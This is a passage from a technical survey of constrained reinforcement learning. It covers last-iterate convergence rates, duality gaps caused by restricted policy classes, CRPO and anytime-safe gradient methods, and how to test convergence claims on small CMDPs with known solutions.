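The first factor describes the progress from the K policy steps, and the second term in the brackets the movement of the target. With K = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first factor is 0.95, so the lag settles at no more than 19 times the target's movement per update. With K = 10, it settles at about 0.6 times that movement. Even a single step keeps the policy close to the target if the multiplier moves slowly enough, and this argument gives a rate of 1/ε⁵ for K = 1.

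A better start improves the rate. If the first policy is already very close to its target, each step of the natural policy gradient roughly squares the error in the log-probabilities, apart from constants, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001. After K steps, the exponent is 2^K. With τ and μ of order ε, the error then settles at about (β/ε)^(2^K). The remaining steps of the proof magnify this error by about 1/ε², so it must be of order ε³ for the final error to be ε. This requires

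β of order ε^(1 + 3/2^K).

The number of multiplier updates is about 1/(βμ), or 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Policy steps per update, K | Exponent of 1/ε | Multiplier updates at ε = 0.1 | Total policy steps at ε = 0.1 | Total policy steps at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 10 million |
| 2 | 2.75 | 560 | 1,100 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 240 | 710 | 170,000 |

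The second policy step reduces the exponent by far the most. As K increases, the exponent approaches 2, the same as for the version that solves the inner problem accurately.

The squaring argument holds only near the target, and the constants decide how near. For K = 1, the bound on the log-probability error e after one update is

(γ/(1 − γ)) × (e + 2d/(τ(1 − γ)))².

When the multiplier moves by a constant amount d per update, this bound can stay finite only if 2d/(τ(1 − γ)) is at most (1 − γ)/(4γ). At τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limits d to about 0.00014, so the multiplier needs at least 7,200 updates to rise from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, it needs about 800,000. The algorithm may well tolerate faster changes, but this proof does not cover them.

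The theorem's policy step also differs from a typical neural update. At the prescribed step size, the new policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the old policy's action-value function, including the entropy bonus. The old policy affects the new one only through Q, so when τ is small, this step can change the policy almost completely. TRPO and PPO limit the change in each update, so one of their updates does not correspond to one of the theorem's K steps.

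### The policy that the algorithm returns

Lu and colleagues' algorithm computes the policy it returns by solving once more at the final multiplier, in a number of steps that grows as log(1/ε). A fixed multiplier is enough here, unlike in the original CMDP, because the entropy bonus makes the best response unique.

The result is sensitive to errors in the multiplier when τ is small. In the two-state problem with τ = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.99 instead of 1 gives v = 0.525, slightly above the limit of 0.5. With τ = 0.01, the same multiplier gives v = 0.73. Reducing the bias therefore requires a more accurate multiplier. The theorem accounts for this with a number of updates that grows as τ shrinks, but anyone who lowers the entropy weight to get a less random policy must also train for longer with smaller multiplier steps.

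When the method uses neural networks, the final solve means training a new policy with a fixed multiplier, and the measured cost no longer corrects any error in that multiplier. If the critic underestimates cost, the new policy could exceed the cost limit, as can happen with CPO, so the user should measure the policy's cost before deploying it. Keeping the last training policy instead avoids the extra work, but the theorem then no longer applies. Lu and colleagues have tested the method only on small tabular problems and leave large control tasks to future work.

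## Extending the proofs to function approximation and continuous spaces

Most of the last-iterate proofs in the previous section assume a tabular policy, which has a separate probability for each action in each state. A robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states, so its policy has to be a formula with a limited number of parameters, such as a log-linear model or a neural network. Researchers have extended convergence proofs to such policies, but only by adding assumptions that tabular proofs don't need.

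### How a restricted policy class creates a duality gap

Tabular proofs use the fact that averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third policy. If a function approximator can represent the first two policies but not the third, the best return may no longer be a concave function of the cost limit, and strong duality can fail.

Suppose a vehicle makes a single steering decision. Passing an obstacle on the left gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, passing on the right gives a reward and cost of 0, and hitting the obstacle gives a reward of −10. The expected cost must not exceed 1/2. The best policy passes on the left or right with equal probability, for an expected reward of 1/2. Many algorithms for continuous control instead draw the steering angle from a normal distribution whose mean is chosen by the network. If this distribution has a small, fixed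 spread, it cannot cover both sides without also covering the obstacle. The best feasible policy in this class always passes on the right, for a reward of 0.

The dual bound is still 1/2. With a multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian is 1/2 on either side of the obstacle, and no other multiplier gives a smaller bound. The duality gap is therefore 1/2, as large as the best possible return. A deeper network wouldn't help, because it would still output only one mean.

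Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for parameterized policies. Let ε be the largest distance between any policy and the closest one in the class, where distance means the summed absolute difference in action probabilities in the worst state. If rewards and costs are at most B per step, the published theorem for one constraint places the dual value of the restricted problem at most

B (1 + m_ε) ε / (1 − γ)

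below the true optimum. Here m_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. The reasoning starts with the best policy under the stricter limit. The closest policy in the class meets the original limit and has almost the same return, while m_ε measures how much return the stricter limit costs.

The power of 1 − γ in this formula appears too low. A lemma in the same paper shows that the shares of time differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and converting shares of time into returns divides by 1 − γ again. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and every policy in the class has a probability of at least 0.0005 of falling at each step, so ε = 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the best possible return is 100 but the best return in the class is about 95.3, a loss of about 4.7. When the constraint has no effect, the published bound allows a loss of 0.1, while the version with (1 − γ)² allows 10.

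With the corrected power, a multiplier of 1, B = 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires ε to be below 0.00005. In the steering problem, ε is at least about 1. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so these networks may be unable to approximate every policy.

They also tested the effect of the policy class in a grid world with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best response to each multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. The researchers then merged neighbouring cells so that the cells shared action probabilities. Coarser merging widened the gap, and at the coarsest level the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

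Their convergence theorem for dual descent has further error terms. One is the error in solving the penalized problem, which must stay below a fixed amount for every multiplier. Another is half the multiplier's step size times the square of the largest possible difference between the cost and its limit. If that difference is 100 and the step size is 0.001, this term is 5. The theorem bounds only the dual value, so it does not cover the policy from the last iteration.

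### Approximating the occupancy measure instead of the policy

Approximating the occupancy measure directly keeps return and cost linear in that measure. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to learn only from a fixed dataset. Its method learns a weight for each state-action pair, equal to the share of time the new policy should spend there divided by the pair's share of the data. The method penalizes weights that break the flow equation and averages the weights over all iterations. It then obtains a single policy by multiplying the data-collecting policy's action probabilities by the average weights and rescaling the results.

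The average is useful here because return and cost are linear in the weights. The dataset has to cover only the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, which helps in safety problems because nobody has to collect data on every dangerous policy. With n samples and enough iterations, the error falls as 1/((1 − γ)√n).

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a convex class of weight functions. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks that each have one hidden layer of 100 units may need 200 units. A deep version therefore loses the convexity that averaging relies on, unless it stores all the networks and averages their outputs.

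### Log-linear policies and a fixed set of pairs

Lu and colleagues extend their method to log-linear policies, in which each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a). At each policy step, the method approximates the action values, which include the entropy bonus, with a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·w. The new action probabilities are proportional to exp(φ(s, a)·w/τ), where τ is the entropy weight. The multiplier's update stays the same.

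The accuracy of the fit depends on which pairs the program uses. Earlier methods often fit the values to data from the current policy, which may never visit the states that matter to the optimal policy. Suppose the value is a linear function of x, where x lies between 0 and 1. If the program measures the value at x = 0 and x = 0.1, with errors of 0.01 and −0.01, the fitted line is off by 0.19 at x = 1. If it measures at x = 0 and x = 1 with errors of the same size, the line is off by at most 0.01 anywhere between them.

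Lu and colleagues apply the same idea in d dimensions. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that at most d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen pairs, suitably weighted, are enough to control the error everywhere. If some linear function is within e of the true value at every pair, a fit to the exact values at the chosen pairs is wrong by at most (1 + √d)e at any pair. With 100 features, the set has at most 5,050 pairs and the factor is 11. The choice of pairs depends only on the features, so the program can keep the same pairs as the policy and multiplier change.

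The October 2026 corollary gives the same rate as in the tabular case, 1/ε^3.5 for one policy step per multiplier update. For a final error of ε, the approximation bias must be of order ε⁴, because errors grow by a factor of about 1/ε³ over the proof. An error in the values produces an error about 1/τ times as large in the log-probabilities, where τ is of order ε, and the remaining steps multiply it by about 1/ε². The least-squares solver's squared error must also be within order ε⁸ of the minimum, and ε⁸ is 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.1.

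The starting distribution no longer has to cover every state, but the program needs accurate values at all the chosen pairs. Getting these values usually requires a simulator that can start an episode from any of those pairs, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

A standard deep implementation breaks the assumption of fixed features, because every gradient step changes the hidden layers. A set of pairs that controlled the error before the step may not do so afterwards. A user could keep the features fixed by training the hidden layers first, freezing them, and then running the log-linear method on the last layer, but the frozen features might still have too large a bias. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation to future work.

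### General parameterizations

Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove last-iterate convergence for a much wider range of policies. Their algorithm, C-PG, handles several constraints and continuous states and actions, and its rate does not depend on the number of states or actions. It alternates gradient steps on the policy's parameters and the multipliers, with a quadratic penalty of weight ω on large multipliers. For a given policy and one constraint, the best multiplier is then the violation divided by ω. The regularized problem is therefore equivalent to subtracting

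max(0, C(π) − b)² / (2ω)

from the return. With ω = 0.01, a violation of 0.5 lowers the objective by 12.5.

The proof assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point within the chosen policy class. This assumption rules out a duality gap, so the theorem does not apply to the steering problem. Montenegro and colleagues point out that the Slater condition can replace the assumption if the class contains all policies that depend only on the current state, but a network of fixed size can generally represent only some of them.

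The proof also assumes weak gradient domination, which connects the length of the gradient with the distance from the best result. For a fixed multiplier, let G be the difference between the best penalized return in the class and that of the current policy. Constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 must exist such that

(length of the gradient)^ψ ≥ αG − β

for all parameters and all permitted multipliers, with ψ between 1 and 2. A policy with zero gradient is then within β/α of the best one.

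The softmax example from the section on convergence theorems shows how restrictive this condition is. If the agent chooses the better of two actions with probability p, and the rewards are 1 and 0, the gradient has length √2 p(1 − p) and the difference G is 1 − p. With ψ = 1 and β = 0, α can be at most √2 p. If p can fall to 0.001, α is at most 0.0014. If p can come arbitrarily close to zero, the inequality requires β/α to be at least 1, and the guarantee then allows a loss of the entire reward. Checking the condition for a neural network would require knowing the best policy for every multiplier.

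Montenegro and colleagues derive two versions of C-PG. One randomizes each action, as most policy gradient methods do. The other randomly draws the parameters of a controller that can itself be deterministic, which may suit a machine that should move smoothly. However, the constraint then applies to the average over all possible controllers, so a single controller can exceed the limit, as a single policy in a mixture can. Both versions can also limit measures of risk, such as the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes.

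As noted earlier, C-PG needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations for general policies, and the method in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024; journal version 2026) needs 1/ε⁴. This method regularizes both the policy and the multiplier, and does not need the coverage assumption. For a target error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the number of gradient evaluations falls from a trillion to 100 million. At that target error, the permitted bias is of order 10⁻¹², and few function classes would have a bias that small.

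Both results need Fisher non-degeneracy. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) gave the proof, mentioned earlier, that log-linear policies never satisfy this condition. An example with a single parameter shows why. Suppose the agent chooses the first of two actions with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The Fisher matrix is then a single number, p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

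| Parameter θ | Probability of the first action | Fisher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Keeping θ between −5 and 5 would give the Fisher value a positive lower bound, but the agent would then choose a dangerous action with probability at least 0.0067 whenever it was available. Over 100 such steps, it would choose the action at least once in 49 percent of episodes.

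Normally distributed policies with a fixed spread and a linear mean can satisfy Fisher non-degeneracy, because their Fisher matrix depends on the features of the visited states and not on how close the policy is to deterministic. But this kind of policy class produces a duality gap in the steering problem. If a ReLU network computes the mean, Fisher non-degeneracy also fails, because different weights can give the same output.

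### CRPO: a proof for wide neural networks

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) proves a global guarantee for neural policies without a multiplier. Its method, introduced in the first section, alternates between steps that raise the return and steps that lower a cost. It stores each policy whose estimated costs are all within their limits plus a tolerance, and returns one of them at random at the end.

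Drawing from the stored policies is safer than drawing from all the policies in training, because a stored policy exceeds a limit by at most the tolerance plus the error in its cost estimate. The guarantee for the return holds only on average over the draw, so it does not cover the last policy, which the program may not have stored.

The proof tracks the distance between the current policy and the best feasible policy. Before each cost-lowering step, the current policy's cost exceeds the best feasible policy's by at least the tolerance, apart from estimation error. With a suitable step size, each of these steps brings the two policies closer, so the run cannot consist entirely of them. Xu and colleagues show that either the program stores many policies or the stored policies are on average at least as good as the best feasible policy.

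In the tabular setting with a softmax policy, the optimality gap and the constraint violation are both at most of order

√(|S| |A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

after T iterations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 requires about 40 million iterations, ignoring constants. Each iteration also needs about T updates of the value estimates, which brings the total to around 10¹⁵.

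The neural theorem covers a softmax policy based on a network with one hidden layer of m units. Training changes only the weights going into these units and keeps them close to their random starting values. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the optimality gap and the violation are at most

1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)).

The second term arises because the network is finite, and it falls very slowly as the width grows. At γ = 0.9 and m = 128, it is about 172, although the return cannot exceed 10 if rewards are at most 1. Doubling the width reduces the term by only 8 percent. Reducing it to 1 would take about 10²⁰ hidden units, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10²⁸.

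A wider network may also need longer training than this bound implies. The theorem's prescribed tolerance contains the term m/((1 − γ)√T), which is m times as large as the corresponding term in the violation bound. Since the program accepts any policy within the tolerance, the violation could be as large as the tolerance. Keeping the m/((1 − γ)√T) term fixed would require T to grow with the square of the width.

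The theorem also assumes that an infinitely wide network of the same type, with weights close to their starting values, can represent the true values of every policy. Such a network behaves much like a linear model with random features. Deep networks usually learn their features, so an ordinary implementation breaks this assumption even if it is very wide.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, one more layer than the theorem covers, and TRPO for the policy steps. The tasks were Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a two-link arm. Each task had two constraints; in Cartpole, the agent had to limit the time it spent in certain areas and at large pole angles. The researchers compared CRPO with a primal-dual method that also used TRPO, and averaged the results over ten runs.

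CRPO's costs fell below their limits sooner and then stayed close to them, while the primal-dual method alternated between enforcing the limits too strictly and too loosely, and earned less reward. CRPO's results also changed little over a wide range of tolerances, whereas the primal-dual method was very sensitive to the multiplier's step size.

Xu and colleagues see the faster drop in cost as support for their theory, in which the violation falls as 1/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/4) in an earlier bound for a primal-dual method. However, the primal-dual agent initially ignored the constraints because its multiplier started at zero, which could produce the same pattern even if both methods converged at the same rate. At this network width, the bound is too loose to predict how fast either program converges.

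### Safe gradient flow: safety at every update

When an agent learns on physical equipment, the policies it uses during training matter as much as the final one. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that lets the user stop training after any update and still have a safe policy, with a chosen probability. It handles continuous policy parameters, states and actions, but guarantees only a stationary point of the constrained problem.

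Let F(θ) = C(π) − b be the difference between cost and limit for a policy with parameters θ, so that F is negative when the policy is safe. The algorithm chooses a step v that maximizes

g·v − ‖v‖²/(2h) subject to αhF(θ) + q·v + ‖v‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where g and q are the gradients of return and cost, h is the step size and α is a positive constant. Without the constraint, the solution is an ordinary gradient step. The quadratic term in the constraint allows for the curvature of the cost. If the gradient of the cost changes at a rate of at most L and h is below 1/L, then

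F(θ + v) ≤ (1 − αh)F(θ).

A safe policy therefore stays safe, and one update can use at most a fraction αh of the remaining margin. The paper describes L as a bound on the slope of the cost, but this argument needs a bound on how fast the slope changes, so L should be the second bound when h is set from the formula.

For example, if the return is θ and F(θ) = θ² − 1, the best safe value is θ = 1. With h = 0.25 and α = 1, ordinary gradient steps from θ = 0.5 go to 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the third breaks the limit. The safe steps go to about 0.65, 0.74 and 0.81, and later ones approach 1 without passing it.

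The solution has the form of a primal-dual step. The program recalculates the multiplier and step size at each update, so the method, like CPO, does not carry over a multiplier from the previous update. But it estimates cost and gradients from complete episodes of the current policy, which avoids the persistent errors a learned critic can introduce.

### The price of a safe update

Estimates from episodes are still noisy, so Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough for the next policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For a small step from a safe policy with k parameters, the larger of their two requirements is approximately

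2kσ² log(k/δ) / M²,

where σ bounds the size of a gradient estimate and M is 1 − αh times the estimated safety margin. Suppose the policy has 100 parameters, γ = 0.9, costs are at most 1 per step, and each component of the gradient of log π(a | s) is at most 1. For long episodes, σ is then about 100. With αh = 0.5, a margin of 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 61 million episodes for one update.

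At a margin of 0.1, it requires 100 times as many. The best policy often lies exactly on the cost limit, so the requirement grows as the algorithm approaches that policy. These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. Extending the guarantee to the whole run adds comparatively little, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In this example, the requirement only doubles for 95 percent confidence that all 1,000 updates are safe.

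The convergence result for this algorithm is that, with enough updates and episodes, at least one policy in the run comes close to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. At a KKT point, no small change to the policy can raise the return to first order without breaking the limit. The policy that comes close is not necessarily the last one, so the user has to identify it by estimating the size of the next step several times for each candidate.

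Mestres and colleagues strengthen these results in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025). The new version handles several constraints and can reuse episodes from earlier policies, so it needs less new data. It can also return to safety from a policy that slightly violates the constraints, again with a chosen probability, and its parameters converge to the set of KKT points with probability one. The proof needs regularity conditions on the constraints. For example, the problem that determines the next step must have a solution that strictly satisfies its constraints at every unsafe policy.

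The researchers tested the later algorithm on a navigation task and on the cart-pole system, and reported better performance than existing methods. In the earlier paper's navigation experiments, they found that adjusting the multiplier and step size at each update worked better than a primal-dual method with a fixed step size. Both tasks are small compared with the robot benchmarks usually used to test deep methods, where collecting enough episodes for the guarantee would be much harder.

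A standard deep implementation also violates the smoothness assumptions. The earlier paper requires the gradient of log π(a | s) to be bounded and to change at a limited rate for all parameters. Log-linear policies with bounded features satisfy this, but a ReLU network does not because its gradient jumps when a hidden unit switches on or off. A normal distribution over unbounded actions also fails, since the gradient grows with the distance between the action and the mean. Smooth activations would remove the jumps, but in a network with several layers the gradient can still grow without limit as the weights grow. The user would then have to keep the weights within a fixed range and find a valid L for that range, since h must be smaller than 1/L.

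## Testing a convergence claim on problems whose solution is known

In a small CMDP, the user can make every assumption behind these proofs hold, compute the best feasible policy and measure exactly how far each policy produced during training is from it. Nobody can check most of those assumptions in a large robot task. If the algorithm converges on the small CMDP, the user can add the approximations from the neural-network version one at a time and see which makes it fail.

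### Choosing and solving a test problem

The test problem should have only randomized optimal policies, so that an algorithm that returns only deterministic policies, or jumps between them, visibly fails. If the constraint lowers the best return, every optimal policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. Randomness is therefore required whenever such a limit differs from the cost of every deterministic policy. Such a limit is easy to find because a finite CMDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies.

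Lu and colleagues use the example of a bandit with two actions and no states to move between. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives a constrained reward of 1, whose average must be at least 0.7. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of taking each action, the linear program is to maximize x₁ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.7, so the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.3.

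A bandit is too simple to test some claims. For example, Lu and colleagues also prove that one policy step per multiplier update can keep the policy close to its moving target. In a bandit, the difference in value between two actions does not depend on the policy, so one step of the prescribed size reaches the target exactly, and the test cannot show whether the policy would lag behind. The two-state problem from the first section has the same weakness if the policy starts the same in both states, because the states then have equal values. Testing this claim requires a problem in which an action changes what the agent can earn later.

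Problems with known solutions can be small. One with 21 states and 4 actions gives a linear program with 84 variables, 21 equations and one inequality for the constraint. Solving a system with one linear equation per state evaluates a policy exactly. Return and cost are the quantities to compare, since several policies with different action probabilities may be optimal.

### Plotting the last policy and the average

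After each update, the user records the optimality gap and the difference between cost and limit for both the current policy and the average of all policies so far. The recorded values need to keep their signs, because a policy that exceeds the limit can have a negative optimality gap.

In the bandit, Lu and colleagues ran NPG-PD, a primal-dual method with natural policy gradient steps, for 1,000 iterations. Let p be the probability of the first action and m the multiplier. With their settings, each iteration adds 1.39(1 − m) to the log-odds of the first action and 0.063(p − 0.3) to the multiplier. If p starts at 1/2 and m at 0, the policy almost always takes the first action for about 50 iterations, then almost never takes it for more than 100, and the cycle repeats. The average of p ends within about 0.03 of the correct 0.3, but most individual policies either fall far short of the required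 0.7 or earn almost no reward.

According to the paper, its own method, which uses a multiplier step of 0.01 and a weight of 0.01 on both regularization terms, converges to zero optimality gap and zero violation. But the multiplier stops changing when p − 0.3 = 0.01m, which gives p = 0.31. The final policy therefore falls 0.01 short of the required 0.7 and earns 0.01 more than the best feasible policy. This error is hard to tell from zero on a plot whose scale runs up to 0.7, but on a logarithmic scale the curve would level off at 0.01.

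### Reading a rate from the plot

If the error after T iterations is proportional to T^(−a), a plot of log error against log T is a straight line with slope −a. For example, an error that falls from 0.10 at 1,000 iterations to 0.032 at 10,000 gives a slope of about −0.5, which matches a 1/√T rate.

A permanent bias can distort the slope. Suppose the error is 10/T + 0.02.

| Iterations | Error | Slope since previous row | Error minus 0.02 |
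|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | −0.60 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | −0.15 | 0.001 |

The algorithm approaches a biased solution at the rate 1/T, although the first two rows suggest a rate close to 1/√T. For a regularized method, the user can also solve the regularized problem separately and measure the distance to that solution.

Oscillation also distorts the estimated rate. The signed error passes through zero twice in each cycle, so its absolute value has sharp dips on a logarithmic plot, and a rate estimated from a point in a dip will be too high. A safer plot shows, for each iteration, the largest absolute error from that iteration to the end of the run. Last-iterate convergence requires this quantity to approach zero as the run gets longer.

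The slope also depends on the unit on the horizontal axis. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove an error of order 1/√T after T multiplier updates. Each update requires a more accurate policy than the last, and reaching a final error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy gradient evaluations in total. The predicted slope is therefore −0.5 against multiplier updates but about −0.17 against gradient evaluations.

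Some rates describe a series of runs with different settings. The 1/ε^3.5 result for dual descent, for example, uses a different step size and different regularization weights for each target error ε. The corresponding slope, about −0.29, appears only if the user does several runs, each with the settings for its target error, and plots final error against run length on log-log axes. Within one run, theory predicts that the distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a constant factor per update until it reaches a floor. This decrease is a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic error axis and a linear iteration axis.

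### What a measured rate can contradict

A convergence rate is usually an upper bound, so an algorithm that converges faster than the theorem requires does not contradict it. Slower convergence contradicts the theorem only if every assumption holds and the constants are known. If the bound is 5/√T, a gap of 0.2 after 10,000 iterations contradicts the theorem, because the bound at that point is 0.05. But if the theorem gives only the order, 1/√T, a constant of 20 would explain the same result.

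A flat curve can also be consistent with a falling bound. If the bound is 100/√T, a gap that stays at 0.2 does not exceed it until after iteration 250,000. The user can look for harder cases by raising the discount factor or reducing the Slater margin. In the bandit, raising the required average from 0.7 to 0.97 reduces the margin from 0.3 to 0.03. Even if the algorithm succeeds on a hard problem, the theorem could still be false for others.

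The intermediate steps of a proof often provide stricter tests because their constants are explicit. With one policy step per update and γ = 0.9, the lemma on how the policy follows its target implies that the distance between them shrinks by at least 5 percent in any update that leaves the multiplier unchanged. In a small CMDP, the user can compute this distance after every update. A single violation larger than rounding error means that the code or the proof contains a mistake.

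### Breaking one assumption at a time

Once the exact version works, the user makes one change, runs the test again and restores the exact version before trying the next change. Even if the algorithm learns from samples, the user should still compute the returns and costs of the plotted policies exactly. Otherwise, measurement noise is hard to separate from poor learning.

| Change | What stays the same | Result to look for |
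|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | Table of probabilities, step sizes | Whether four times as many episodes per update halve the random error |
| Linear features | Exact target values, step sizes | An error that remains however long training lasts |
| Neural network | Exact target values, a separate input for each state | Failure even though the network is large enough to represent the table |
| Fixed step sizes | Table of probabilities, exact values | A floor that falls when the steps are smaller |

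Giving the network a separate input for each state helps locate the cause of a failure. If the network still fails, the optimizer or the shared weights are at fault. If it fails only with ordinary inputs such as coordinates, those inputs may not distinguish the states well enough. The four changes can also interact, and testing every combination takes 16 versions, which is feasible for a problem of this size.

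Suppose the regularized method in the bandit problem estimates the constrained reward from 100 pulls per update instead of computing it. To first order, sampling noise then makes p fluctuate around 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, which is larger than the bias from regularization. A multiplier step ten times smaller reduces the standard deviation to about 0.005, but the multiplier then needs more than 1,400 updates to rise from 0 to 1, and the published run has only 950.

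In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested a program on a synthetic linear CMDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The program samples episodes, estimates action values with a bonus for uncertainty, and fits a log-linear policy. The final policies were stable with regularization and oscillated more without it.

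This comparison isolates the effect of regularization, since both versions use samples and features. The proof has separate error terms for the critic and the policy, and when the solution is known, a user could measure both to find out how much error these parts cause. The critic term bounds how far the critic overestimates the value of the current policy. The policy term bounds how much progress toward the regularized optimum is lost when the program fits the ideal update with a log-linear policy. Replacing the critic with exact values leaves only the policy term.

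The fitting condition also only requires the features to represent differences in value between actions in the same state, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the policy unchanged. If every action in a state is worth either 100 or 101, the features need to capture the difference of 1 but not the shared 100.

### Six methods on two small problems

Lu and colleagues tested their dual descent method, which takes one policy step per update, against five earlier methods on two tabular problems. In the constrained cliff world, which has 21 states and 4 actions, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The goal and the chasm both give a constrained reward of 0, and everything else gives 1, so the constraint limits how often the agent can collect its reward. The deep sea treasure problem has 25 states, 2 actions and two landmines. The agent moves down one row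 at each step and has to keep going right to reach the treasure.

In the experiments, the new method approached zero gap and zero violation fastest, without oscillating. The earlier augmented Lagrangian paper also used the cliff world, where its method converged smoothly while NPG-PD oscillated.

For each method, Lu and colleagues ran a grid search and kept the setting with the smallest final optimality gap among those whose final violation was at most 0.001. The methods had similar computing budgets per run, but the grids differed greatly in size.

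| Method | Settings tried | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Dual descent, one policy step | 4 | 950 updates, plus 50 policy steps before and 50 after |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3 | 10 multiplier updates with 100 policy steps each |
| Ding and colleagues (2023), regularized | 75 | 1,000 updates |
| Müller and colleagues | 75 | 1,000 updates |
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated dual descent | 16 | 100 multiplier updates with 10 policy steps each |
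| ReLOAD | 25 | 1,000 updates |

Selecting each method's best setting favours methods that respond well to tuning, because it ignores how many settings fail. A larger grid also makes a lucky success more likely. Suppose an oscillating method has a 5 percent chance of finishing close to the solution at any given setting. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one finishes close is 98 percent with 75 settings and 19 percent with four. Four of the five earlier methods had larger grids here than the new method, and the fifth, the augmented Lagrangian method, had only one setting fewer, so the new method's success is unlikely to come from a longer search.

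The rule can also make a competitor look worse. Because it depends only on the final policy, it may select an oscillating run that happens to end near the solution over a steady run that ends slightly farther away. The published curve then shows oscillations that a different setting would have avoided.

Lu and colleagues set both regularization weights of their method to 0.0001 without searching over them. With an optimal multiplier of 1, this causes a violation of only 0.0001. The regularized method of Ding and colleagues has a single weight, chosen from 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. If that method converges with the same multiplier, a weight of 0.01 causes a violation of 0.01, so the rule rejects the two larger values. The tolerance is fairly loose in deep sea treasure. The required constrained return is 9.99 out of a possible 10, which allows a loss of 0.01 from hitting landmines, and a violation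 of 0.001 exceeds this allowance by 10 percent.

Users can't apply the selection rule to a large task, because computing the optimality gap requires the optimal return. A more realistic test would be to choose the settings on one problem and report the results on another, along with the share of settings that satisfied the limit.

The experiments also leave the paper's main theoretical claims largely untested. The new proofs do not need the coverage assumption, but the assumption holds in the experiments because every episode starts in a uniformly random state. Starting all episodes in one corner would test whether the method works without it. The step sizes are also much larger than the proof allows. For deep sea treasure, with γ = 0.9 and a regularization weight of 0.0001, the argument behind the 1/ε^3.5 rate allows the multiplier to move by at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per update, so it could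 rise by only about 0.00013 over 950 updates. The good results are evidence that the method works with the larger steps, but the theorem does not explain why.

### The same task with a table and with a network

Moskovitz and colleagues compared a table with a small network on the two-state problem, whose solution is known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on two larger maps. The agent drives through a grid city and chooses between options, behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. A critic estimates the probability that an option will stay safe until it ends, and a shield makes unsafe options less likely in proportion to this estimate.

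Their theorem assumes finitely many reachable states and options of at most N steps. Starting from any estimates between 0 and 1, N exact updates of every state then give the correct safety probabilities. Neither program makes exact updates, since both learn from observed transitions. The versions that learn during training differ in five ways:

| Part | Tabular critic | Neural critic |
|---|---|---|
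| Estimate | One number per cell, time of day and option | Network with one or two hidden layers |
| Update | One step toward the new target | 2 or 8 Adam steps per decision |
| Data | Latest transition | Batches of 128 from up to 500,000 stored transitions |
| Future safety | Current table | Slowly updated copy of the network |
| Output | Stored probability | Sigmoid raised to the power 2 or 4 |

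Ascari and colleagues ran the comparison with ten seeds per version and 500,000 steps per run. This is a fair test of two complete programs, but a difference between them could come from any of the five changes. The user could separate the effects of these changes by, for example, giving the table stored transitions first and introducing the network later.

The tabular version also departs from the theory. On the smaller map, its step size is 1, so each new target replaces the old estimate. If an option leads to safety with probability 0.7 and to an accident otherwise, the estimate may be 1 after a good outcome and 0 after a bad one, but it never settles at 0.7. An estimate of 0 also stops the shield from choosing the option in that state again, which can make the error permanent. On the larger map, the step size of 0.99 keeps 1 percent of the old estimate, so the shield can still choose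 the option after a bad outcome.

Both critics on the smaller map also lack the car's previous move, since they receive only its position and whether it is school time. With probability 0.3, the car repeats that move instead of making the chosen one, so the risk of turning left depends on which way the car was already going. The critics therefore give the same estimate whether the car was moving toward pedestrians or away from them. Comparing the table with the network cannot reveal this error, because both share it.

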